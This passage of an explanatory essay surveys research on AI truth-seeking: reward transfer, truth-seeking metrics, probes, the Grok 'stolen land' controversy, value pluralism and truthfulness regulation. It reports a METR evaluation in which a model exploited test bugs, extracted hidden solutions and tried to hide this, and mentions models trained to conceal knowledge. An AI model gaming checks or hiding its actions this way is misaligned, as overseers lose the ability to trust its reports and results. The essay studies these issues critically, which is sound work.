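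Most questions have no such checker, so it matters whether the improvement carries over to them. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. It trained some copies with a checker and others with a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer. The reward model scored responses without being given the correct answers.

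| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Many subjects with a checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with a checker also made the model better at writing code, but not at answering science questions. The science test, GPQA Diamond, has only 198 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. General-Reasoner, a 2025 model trained from the same base model on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects, scored 50.0 on this test, so broader training may help if there is enough of it.

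Training with a checker raised the model's chat scores, but they stayed far below those of the model trained on chat. The scores measure how often another AI preferred the model's response to a rival model's, not whether the responses became more accurate, so the study provides little evidence about truthfulness on questions without a checker.

More surprisingly, the chat training improved mathematics almost as much as the checker did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correct reasoning. It is also possible that a few hours of training mostly brought out abilities the pretrained model already had. Errors of reasoning on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20%, so the improvement wasn't just tidier formatting. The checker did better on the hardest problems, from the AIME, raising the score from 7.7% to 14.3%, while the chat training raised it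 to 11.7%. But if a reward for pleasing responses produces most of the same gain, better mathematics is weak evidence that a model has learned to aim at the truth in general.

### When the score is not success

A model can also pass a check without doing the task. In June 2026 the research organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate how long a task it could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done, and it cheated at a higher rate than any other publicly tested model.

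The estimates that METR (2026) published depend almost entirely on how one counts the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measure of what the model can do. Counting cheating as failure, its usual practice, may underestimate the model, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives credit for finding the answer instead of working it out. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

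Measuring the score more precisely would not help, because the score no longer shows whether the model did the work. The evaluation also doesn't show why this model cheats. But if a checker accepts a copied solution during training, the model gets the same reward as it would for an honest one, and training makes copying more frequent.

### Seven ways of failing to seek truth

If a right answer can come from cheating, developers might do better to test how a model reasons. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* takes this approach, listing seven failures and trying to measure each:

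| Failure | What it looks like | How the study measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing confusion | Lengthy technical detail that skips gaps in the basic ideas | An AI judge's ratings |
| Over-optimising for acceptability | Failing to name relevant sex differences when asked to design a sport at which men and women do equally well | An AI judge's ratings |
| Parroting common wisdom | Applying familiar ideas that have little to do with the problem | An AI judge's ratings |
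| Confirmation bias | Reasoning that drifts towards the model's first opinion | How well the first opinion predicts later changes |
| Latent sycophancy | Worse reasoning after the user supports a wrong answer that is easy to justify | A comparison with and without the user's opinion |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Answers to different questions that don't fit together | How well another model predicts each answer from the rest |
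| Lack of falsifiability | Vague claims that no evidence could count against | How much the answer helps another model predict relevant facts, such as web-search results |

The first six measures looked usable. The best AI judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.595 with human ratings, similar to the agreement between two panels of reviewers on papers for a major AI conference in 2021. It is unclear whether the judge would stay reliable if developers trained a model to get high ratings from it. The inconsistency measure extends the mutual predictability used in Internal Coherence Maximization to answers of any length.

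The measure of falsifiability failed. It was based on the idea that a claim with real content should help somebody predict something, but different predictor models disagreed about which answers helped, and the results did not correlate with scores on LMArena, the leaderboard of users' preferences. The suspected cause is that the measure picked up accidental links between words. For example, an answer that lists the candidates in an election could make their names easier to predict in a search result without claiming anything about who will win. The lack of correlation with LMArena isn't very damaging, since vague answers can be popular, but the disagreement between predictors suggests that the measure was mostly noise.

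The study then trained models on some of the measures and tested them on others. About half the time, the training had no benefit or did harm outside the setting it was meant for. Only two combinations showed significant transfer. Training for consistency on conceptual questions reduced confusion, and training for accuracy on forecasts improved consistency. A separate test compared system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Across those prompts, accuracy at forecasting did not correlate with accuracy at predicting the outcome of academic reviews.

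Reinforcement learning with the Brier score as the reward improved forecasting. The model became better calibrated and better at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, which fits the Brier score being a proper scoring rule. Fine-tuning on examples improved forecasts overall but made calibration worse. The training also made the model somewhat less likely to prefer acceptable answers to accurate ones. Training on the other measures did not make forecasts more accurate.

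A method called reasoning coverage transferred much better. It lists the considerations in a person's written answer and rewards the model for the share of them that the model also mentions. The model isn't penalized for extra considerations or a different conclusion, so it can learn from a person with good ideas and poor judgement. This training led to large improvements on different subjects and measures, mostly because the model learned to use much longer reasoning. However, a model can also earn the reward by listing everything it can think of, and the gains seemed to be in brainstorming, with no obvious improvement in judgement. Training on coverage first and then on the Brier score worked poorly, although the two might seem complementary.

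The author describes the study as "stage-setting" and not conclusive. The results suggest that truth-seeking may be a collection of separate skills, each needing its own training. But noisy measures would also make transfer between the tests look weak, even if all the tests measured a single skill.

### Predictable changes of mind

The measure of confirmation bias relies on the fact that a rational person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. New evidence can move a forecaster in either direction, but if she says the chance of rain is 70% and expects to say 80% after thinking it over, she should say 80% now. The doctor whose estimate of pneumonia would move from 50% to either 80% or 20%, with equal chances, meets this requirement.

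He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models do too. They fitted a line to many changes of belief:

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + M\, b_{\text{before}} + \text{error}$$

Here *b* is the model's probability for a claim, β₀ is a constant and *M* is the Martingale Score. If belief changes are unpredictable, *M* should be close to zero. With a score of 0.1, a claim that starts at 80% will on average gain five percentage points more than one that starts at 30%. High probabilities then tend to rise further, or low ones to fall further, as the model reasons.

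The researchers gave six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, forecasting questions, posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o rated the confidence expressed in the text at each stage. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the Reddit posts. Telling models to think critically made almost no difference overall, with an average of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no instruction. When a model debated forecasts with a copy of itself, none of the scores differed significantly from zero, though these scores seem to be less precise.

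Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings are unlikely to explain the positive scores. If GPT-4o rates a model's starting confidence too high, the later change looks too small, which pushes the score down. But the positive scores could have causes other than confirmation bias. Writers often start cautiously and end firmly without changing their minds. A model may also start out underconfident. If events to which it first gives a 60% chance happen 80% of the time, good reasoning should raise its probabilities, and the score will be positive.

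The link with accuracy therefore matters. On forecasting questions, Martingale Scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores. For step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always saying 50%, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score slightly worse than that. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate the link for conference papers, where the decisions used as ground truth are unreliable. They also did not systematically study how reinforcement learning on reasoning affects the Martingale Score.

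The Martingale Score paper suggests using the score as a training objective. On its own this would be risky, because a model that never updates its beliefs gets exactly zero, the best possible score. The LatGPT that believed its church texts could pass by ignoring every astronomical observation. Adding a reward for accuracy would help on questions with known outcomes, but the score is most attractive for questions without known outcomes.

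### Looking inside the model

Developers might avoid the problem of gaming if they could read a model's beliefs directly. As a model processes text, each layer of its network represents every token as a list of numbers. A probe is a small program trained to find a pattern in these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Researchers think of the weights as a direction in the model's internal space. If statements labelled "true" tend to lie further along that direction than statements labelled "false", even on a subject the probe wasn't trained on, the model may contain a signal of truth.

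But the labels come from people, so the probe might find what people would accept instead of what is true. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method that needs no labels. It gives the model a question with the answer "yes" and again with the answer "no", then looks for a direction that assigns the two versions probabilities that add up to 1 and are not both near a half. Such directions often separated right answers from wrong ones, but other properties can meet the same conditions. If a prompt mentions someone's opinion, that person agrees with one answer and disagrees with the other, so the person's agreement also passes the test. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that the method could pick up a character's opinion instead of the right answer. This is the isolation objection again, since consistency alone didn't determine which property the probe had found.

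True and false may also be too few categories. If a model's training data never mentioned the city of Bissau, the model may not represent the claim that Bissau is in Congo as either true or false, but a probe with two categories will still label it one or the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third category, "neither". They tested probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. For the "neither" statements, they made up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

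Standard probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even when an added procedure let them abstain. They also did worse on subjects they had not been trained on. In some settings, asking the model directly worked better, although models tended to overuse one answer. A new three-category probe that used every token instead of only the last was more accurate and transferred better between subjects.

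To check whether the model uses what this probe found, the researchers shifted the model's internal state along the "true" direction and measured how much this affected the probability of the correct continuation compared with a random one. The standardised effect was 0.44, compared with 0.16 for one common probe. An older probe reached 0.41 despite classifying statements poorly, so a direction can influence a model's answers without reliably indicating which statements the model treats as true.

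The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, as they would have been if the model placed all three kinds of statement on one line with "neither" in the middle. But the invented statements contain unfamiliar names, which a probe might use to recognise them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that they need to test more natural examples. Their statements were also short and in English, and the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

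Asking a model what it believes may be enough when it has no reason to hide anything. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from many of its responses and uses that belief to predict its other responses. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but for weak models it predicted much less well. But a model can use information that it denies having. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*.

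A reliable probe would be most valuable in such cases. It would expose the LatGPT that privately accepted heliocentrism but told the clergyman it was false. The probe would also detect a sincere belief that the Sun goes round the Earth in the LatGPT that trusted its church texts, but the developers would still need an astronomer to tell them that this belief was wrong.

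## What should a system do where the tests do not settle the question, and who decides?

An astronomer can correct a belief about the Sun, but many questions people ask an AI mix facts with disputed words and moral judgements. In February 2026 Musk praised a new version of xAI's chatbot, Grok 4.20, for answering "no" when asked whether America is on stolen land. Fox News reports that in the screenshots he posted, ChatGPT's short answer was "yes", Google's Gemini called the answer complex, and Claude eventually answered "yes". Landymore adds in Futurism's *Elon Musk Boasts That Grok Says America Isn’t Built on Stolen Land* that Claude called the question contested and gave the case for each side.

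The full answers conflict less than the one-word versions do. Grok replied that the United States "is not simply 'on stolen land'". ChatGPT said the country acquired much of its land through conquest, coercion, broken treaties and forced removal. Both could be true if settlers stole some of the land and acquired the rest in other ways.

### What the stolen-land question asks

Part of the question is about what happened, which historians can check against documents. In an 1868 treaty, the United States reserved the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, for the Sioux and agreed that no later sale of the land would be valid unless three quarters of the adult Sioux men signed. After prospectors found gold there, the government collected signatures from about 10% of those men, and Congress took the land anyway in 1877. The treaty survives, so historians with opposite politics can read the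 same clause. Other land changed hands more peacefully, as when William Penn bought land from the Lenape in the 1680s. How much of the country was bought and how much was seized is still a factual question, though it would be hard to work out.

Grok's answer also included the factual claim that every habitable piece of land on Earth had changed hands several times, long before 1492. This claim fails Popper's test, because Mauritius is habitable and nobody lived there until the Dutch settled it in 1638. The weaker claim that most peoples have at some point taken land from others is well supported, but it doesn't show whether a particular taking was theft, since stolen land can be stolen again.

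The answer also depends on what "stolen" means. The Black Hills qualify if it means "taken without the owner's consent", but if it means "taken in breach of the taker's own law", the answer varies from place to place. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government had to compensate the Sioux for the Black Hills. In 1955 it had ruled that the government owed a group of Tlingit people in Alaska nothing for timber sold from land they had long occupied, because Congress had never recognised the land as theirs. It is also unclear whether all of America has to be stolen land for the answer to be "yes", or only much of it. No experiment can show which meaning is correct, but once a speaker chooses one, the documents are often enough to answer the question, just as "water boils at 100°C" becomes testable once somebody specifies the air pressure.

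The remaining questions, whether the takings were wrong and whether anyone owes anything for them today, are moral. Two people can agree about every treaty and still answer them differently. One test does apply, a version of Nozick's invariance, which requires the verdict to stay the same when the countries' names are changed. Someone who condemns one country for seizing its neighbour's land and excuses another for doing the same must point to a relevant difference. The test can expose favouritism, but it can't show which principle is right, because a person can pass it by condemning both seizures or by excusing both.

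### What Grok's answer shows

xAI's defence, in a statement to Fox News, was that Grok 4.20 was "engineered to pursue maximum truth" and gives evidence-based answers, while a "woke mind virus" has damaged every other major model. Musk's own praise was that Grok doesn't equivocate. That is not a sign of truth when a question has several meanings, because a one-word answer hides which of them the speaker has in mind. Supporters posted other comparisons of the same kind. Asked for a yes or no on whether President Trump was right to authorise a strike on Iran, Grok answered "yes" and ChatGPT "no", while Gemini and Claude declined to choose. The right answer depends on forecasts nobody could yet check and on how much weight to give different harms, so neither "yes" nor "no" is evidence that a system seeks truth.

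Landymore calls Grok's answer a comforting oversimplification and argues that killing and displacing Native Americans plainly amounts to stealing their land. His facts are sound, but he takes the first meaning of "stolen" for granted. A month earlier, Kirschenbaum (2026) had made a broader criticism in *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon*. Users of Musk's social network X routinely ask Grok whether a post is true, and Musk's company controls how Grok answers. As evidence of manipulation, Kirschenbaum cites two mistakes. Grok judged Musk a better role model than Jesus, and for hours it misnamed the man who disarmed a gunman at Bondi beach. The first is better evidence, although Musk blamed it on users who had tricked Grok. Any chatbot that trusted false early reports could have made the second mistake.

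When Futurism put the stolen-land question to Grok, it got a very different answer. Grok replied that the country was largely built on land that Indigenous peoples had controlled, and that many historians and legal scholars describe how much of it was acquired as theft, coercion or violation of treaties. Landymore doesn't give the exact wording of Futurism's question, and a chatbot's answers also vary at random, so we can't tell from this one comparison why the answers differed. Still, the differing answers make Musk's screenshot weak evidence of what Grok "believes". A developer who wanted to find out would have to ask the question many times in many wordings, as Ding did when he shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions.

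### Values that may not form a system

For factual questions, an AI can sometimes work out what its training text left out. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave this as a reason for optimism in a 2024 interview, saying that "all the true things are connected in the world" while lies don't fit in. Queloz (2025) accepts in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that this could work in subjects such as geography and physics. Suppose there is one cross in a three-by-three grid. If we know it is in the middle row but not in the right-hand square of that row, we can infer it isn't in the right-hand column. Le Verrier found Neptune by a much harder inference of the same kind.

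Queloz doubts that this works for values. His argument draws on value pluralism, a view he takes mainly from the philosophers Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams:

1. There are many distinct values, such as honesty, kindness, liberty and equality, and they are not all versions of a single value.
2. These values can conflict, so that people sometimes have to sacrifice one for another.
3. No common unit or general ranking settles every conflict.
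4. So truths about values don't fit together closely enough for us to infer the missing ones from the ones we know.
5. So a language model will find it harder to fill gaps and correct errors in what it has learned about values.

He supports step 4 by comparing how we respond to conflicts between factual beliefs and between beliefs about what we ought to do. If a traveller believes that Paris is both west and east of Prague, she should trust both beliefs less until she has found the mistake. If she believes she ought to be honest about a friend's terrible play and also ought to be kind, she may have made no mistake. Whichever she chooses, she can reasonably regret what she gave up. A developer who changed one of these two moral beliefs to make a model consistent would make its picture of human values less accurate.

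Queloz sometimes describes truths about values as inconsistent, which is a stronger claim than the argument needs. "Honesty is a reason to tell her" and "kindness is a reason not to" don't contradict each other, and both can be true. The friend has no rule for deriving a verdict from them. Ordinary consistency therefore still applies to values, but it leaves more questions open than it does in geography. A model can also make some safe inferences. If it is wrong to break a promise to Ann for a trivial gain, it is wrong to break the same promise to Ben unless the two cases differ in a relevant way.

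Representing conflicts explicitly helps only up to a point. Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model that takes a description of a situation, such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, and generates 100 values, rights and duties that might bear on it. It filters out the irrelevant and repetitive ones and scores the rest for relevance and for whether they support or oppose the action. This could remind someone of a consideration they had missed. But Kaleido learned from examples that GPT-4 had written, so a high relevance score mostly shows that GPT-4 would probably have mentioned the value, not how much the value should count.

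Queloz also argues that even an excellent adviser can't make the decision for somebody. A person choosing between philosophy and consulting might have a complete list of each one's advantages and still have to judge which matter most to her. Another person with the same list could reasonably choose differently. This is convincing for careers but less so for the Black Hills, where the Sioux also have a claim, so a person can't justify a decision just by what matters most to her.

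### Realists and reflective equilibrium

Some philosophers reject step 1 or step 3. Utilitarians hold that every value matters only as far as it contributes to well-being or the satisfaction of preferences, which gives all values a common unit. The psychologist Joshua Greene favours this approach for AI partly because we would need clear and consistent values before we could put them into machines. That is a good reason to want such a system, but not evidence that it is true. Kantians argue that a person can't have a duty to do the impossible, so when two duties seem to conflict, at least one of them was not really a duty. Pluralists find this hard to reconcile with the regret people feel after choosing between the two.

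Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Some realists expect the apparent disorder to shrink as moral philosophy improves. Derek Parfit argued in 2011 that the best versions of three rival theories, including Kant's and a form of consequentialism, agree about which acts are wrong, and he compared their defenders to climbers on different sides of the same mountain. Critics reply that he had to revise the theories considerably to make them agree.

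Other realists accept that values are unsystematic. In 1930 W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises and repairing harm one has done, and held that they are objectively binding although no rule ranks them. Queloz notes that the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell also considers unsystematic values fully compatible with realism. So even if Queloz's argument succeeds, morality could still be objective, but an AI could find fewer moral truths than factual ones by using coherence.

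Defenders of reflective equilibrium think coherence is still very useful. Reflective equilibrium is John Rawls's name for going back and forth between judgements and principles, revising either until they fit together. A person might start with a judgement she is very sure of, such as that a thief's grandchildren should return a stolen painting. She then looks for a principle that explains it, perhaps that property taken by force still belongs to the victim's heirs. Applied to land, the principle might require evicting millions of people who have done nothing wrong. If she can't accept that, she might change the principle so that the heirs are owed compensation instead of the land, or change her mind about the painting.

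On this view, moral beliefs don't have to form a system at the start, because the person makes them more systematic over time. The method is also compatible with pluralism, since her final principles can include several conflicting values. But the isolation objection is that a slave owner could bring his judgements and principles into perfect agreement and still be terribly wrong. Norman Daniels and others reply that the method should also include scientific and social theories, which would count against the false beliefs about race that slave owners relied on. This helps, but as with coherence in general, the result depends on how credible the starting judgements are. A language model would take those judgements from its training text and its developers, so two models could each reach equilibrium and still disagree.

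### Negligent falsehoods

A system therefore needs a policy for questions it can't settle. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose requiring AI systems to avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a contemporary AI could feasibly have recognised as such. This standard doesn't require anybody to know the whole truth. They chose truthfulness over honesty because judges can't easily find out what a system believes, and because a rule against lying would reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods.

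Their example is an AI that sells hats and claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The judges would ask two questions:

1. Is the claim likely to be false? They can use any evidence, including evidence that emerged later.
2. Was the mistake avoidable? They can compare the claim with what other AI systems would say about the same hats, given the information available at the time.

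A system is compared with others because a company could otherwise escape blame by deploying a weak one. The standard would rise as the other systems improved.

Evans and colleagues suggest penalising overconfident statements, and allowing hedged ones, when the judges don't know how to settle a question. An AI could not assert outright that a high minimum wage never reduces employment, but it could say that the evidence seems to point that way and that many people read it differently. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Attaching a probability is not enough to count as hedging. "I have considered all the evidence, and God is exactly 72% likely to exist" is very confident, because it implies that further evidence would hardly change the figure.

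Evans and colleagues also suggest how to treat ambiguous statements. Judges would score a statement's accuracy under each meaning and weight the scores by how likely listeners are to understand it that way. Suppose that 60% of listeners take the stolen-land question to be about much of the country and 40% take it to be about all of it. If "no" has an accuracy of 0.05 on the first reading and 0.95 on the second, its score is

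$$0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.95 = 0.41$$

If "yes" has the reverse scores, it gets 0.59. These invented numbers illustrate that neither one-word answer would do well. A reply saying that the government took much of the land without consent and bought some of it fairly would score close to 1 on either reading.

A skilled deceiver could still mislead people using only hedged or true statements, for example by choosing the evidence that suits its case. Evans and colleagues recommend asking follow-up questions, such as "Would I significantly change my mind about this if I researched it for a day?" A false answer might itself be a negligent falsehood. Such questions help only if the user thinks to ask them and the judges can check the answers, which is hard when the system understands the subject better than the judges do.

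### When the judges are wrong

An obvious objection is that somebody has to apply this standard. A government could appoint judges who share its politics, and their rulings could shape later ones, especially if later judges rely on AI systems that earlier judges approved. Honest judges can also be wrong. In 1616, a panel of theologians in Rome ruled that the idea that the Sun stands still was foolish and absurd in philosophy.

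Evans and colleagues take this seriously, comparing the worst case to the Ministry of Truth in *1984*, and suggest several safeguards. The rules should target only egregious falsehoods, and a system should be free to express almost any view with suitable caveats, including that the judges would probably call it false. Judges should rely on evidence instead of precedent and keep reviewing their decisions. Splitting the work among several bodies, or using a decentralised process like Wikipedia's, would make it harder for one group to control the result, but having more bodies also makes it more likely that someone captures at least one. Evans and colleagues add that some rules on AI falsehoods will probably appear anyway, so they should be designed carefully.

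Allowing caveats is the most useful of these safeguards. It would have let LatGPT tell the clergyman that the Earth may go round the Sun, although the Church disagrees. But it doesn't protect plain statements of fact. Captured judges could declare it an open question whether the United States broke its treaty with the Sioux, and a system that stated the fact without a caveat would then count as "overconfident". Whoever decides which questions are settled therefore has a great deal of power, even if they never ban an opinion. Publishing the evidence behind each decision would at least let outsiders see when the judges were misusing that power.

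### Rules that ask for truth

Several current rules and company policies call for truth from AI systems, but they leave most of the testing for it to whoever applies them.

| Rule | Test of truth it names | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| US order on federal procurement, July 2025 | None, though it gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | Agencies that buy language models |
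| Draft US order on state AI laws, November 2025 | None | Nobody, because the president signed a different version |
| Signed US order on state AI laws, December 2025 | None, though it protects "truthful outputs" | The Department of Commerce and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| FTC's proposed policy statement, July 2026 | Whether a company misleads reasonable consumers about its system | The FTC |
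| OpenAI's Model Spec | Evidence and reliable sources | OpenAI, and its models as they answer |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Evidence and sound reasoning | Anthropic, and Claude as it answers |

The procurement order requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), its purpose is to stop ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion from making AI less accurate. The order also requires models to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which is close to what Evans and colleagues recommend. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance mainly directing agencies to collect documents from suppliers, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and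 to make sure users can report bad answers. These documents can help an agency find a problem, but they don't provide a way to decide whether a disputed answer is true.

The draft order on state laws went further, saying that the country's AI rules "must prioritize truth". Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI-governance professionals, quotes this demand and points out that philosophers have several theories of what truth is. Hendrix (2025), in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, reports that the draft also asked the Department of Commerce to identify state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs". A more serious problem is that the draft gave no way to check whether an answer is true.

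According to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), the administration apparently paused the draft after it leaked. On 11 December Trump signed a revised version, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The revised order drops the demand to prioritise truth but keeps the phrase "truthful outputs" without defining it. As an example of a threat to truth, it cites a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, claiming that the law may force models to produce false results. This confuses what a model states with what its user decides. A law could require a bank to change how it approves loans without requiring its model to misstate anyone's chance of repaying one. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes that the Colorado law did not expressly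 require ideological bias, and that the state has since repealed and replaced it.

The signed order also required the FTC, which enforces consumer-protection law, to explain when such state laws conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's proposed statement of July 2026, it is deceptive for a company to secretly steer its system towards goals that users did not ask for and would not expect. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains that mistakes caused by the limits of the technology don't count as deception. Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026) says that a company can also avoid liability by disclosing its system's aims, provided it doesn't bury the disclosure in its terms of service.

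This tests whether the company is honest about its product, so a system could pass while being wrong about almost everything. The test is easier to apply than a test of truth, but to show that a company has distorted an answer about the Black Hills, the FTC would still need some idea of what an undistorted answer looks like. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

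The two companies' documents give more guidance about disputed questions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them to take an objective point of view, describe the significant positions fairly, and give each attention in proportion to its support, particularly from reliable sources. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence even where official bodies disagree. It also asks Claude to give balanced information where reasonable people differ and generally not to share its opinions on heated political topics, but to state clear facts plainly even if they are unwelcome.

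Under either document, a good answer about stolen land would report the broken treaty as a fact, explain how the answer depends on the meaning of "stolen", and give the main moral positions. Both documents still depend on judgements about which sources are reliable and which questions are really contested, and the company that makes those judgements also sells the product. Outsiders can read the documents and compare them with what the models do, which is an advantage over an unexplained promise to pursue maximum truth.

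### Measuring even-handedness

Outsiders and developers have tried to measure whether models favour one political side. OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any detectable political bias. The figure covers ordinary use, most of which has nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, nearly 1% of the political responses could be biased and the figure would still be correct. OpenAI uses one of its own models to check responses for signs of bias, such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as ChatGPT's own.

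In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and another in favour of the Republicans'. A Claude model judged whether the two responses were equally thorough and helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 94% and 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Newer models have replaced most of these, and small differences mean little because Anthropic's own model graded the responses. Grok's high score shows that a model can treat paired requests alike and still, in a later version, give the one-sided answers that Musk advertised.

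Other researchers have asked Americans how slanted AI answers seem. Fox News reports that Dartmouth College's Polarization Research Lab, which used such ratings, ranked Gemini as the least political. These ratings measure perceptions, which matter for trust but can be wrong about the facts.

None of these methods tests whether the answers are true. A model that invented equally persuasive statistics for both parties could get a perfect score on paired requests. Requiring equal results can also make a model less accurate. Suppose an AI checks 100 claims from each of two parties, and 30 of the first party's claims and 20 of the second's are false. An accurate AI will reject 30 and 20, which looks biased. To reject 25 from each, it would have to accept at least five false claims from the first party and reject at least five true ones from the second.

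A fairer test would keep the evidence the same and change only the party. Researchers could put the same statistical error in a speech by a Democrat and a speech by a Republican, then check whether a model catches it in both. Because they would know the error was there, the test would measure accuracy as well as even-handedness. It would not work for the moral part of the stolen-land question, where nobody can plant an error that both sides would recognise as one.
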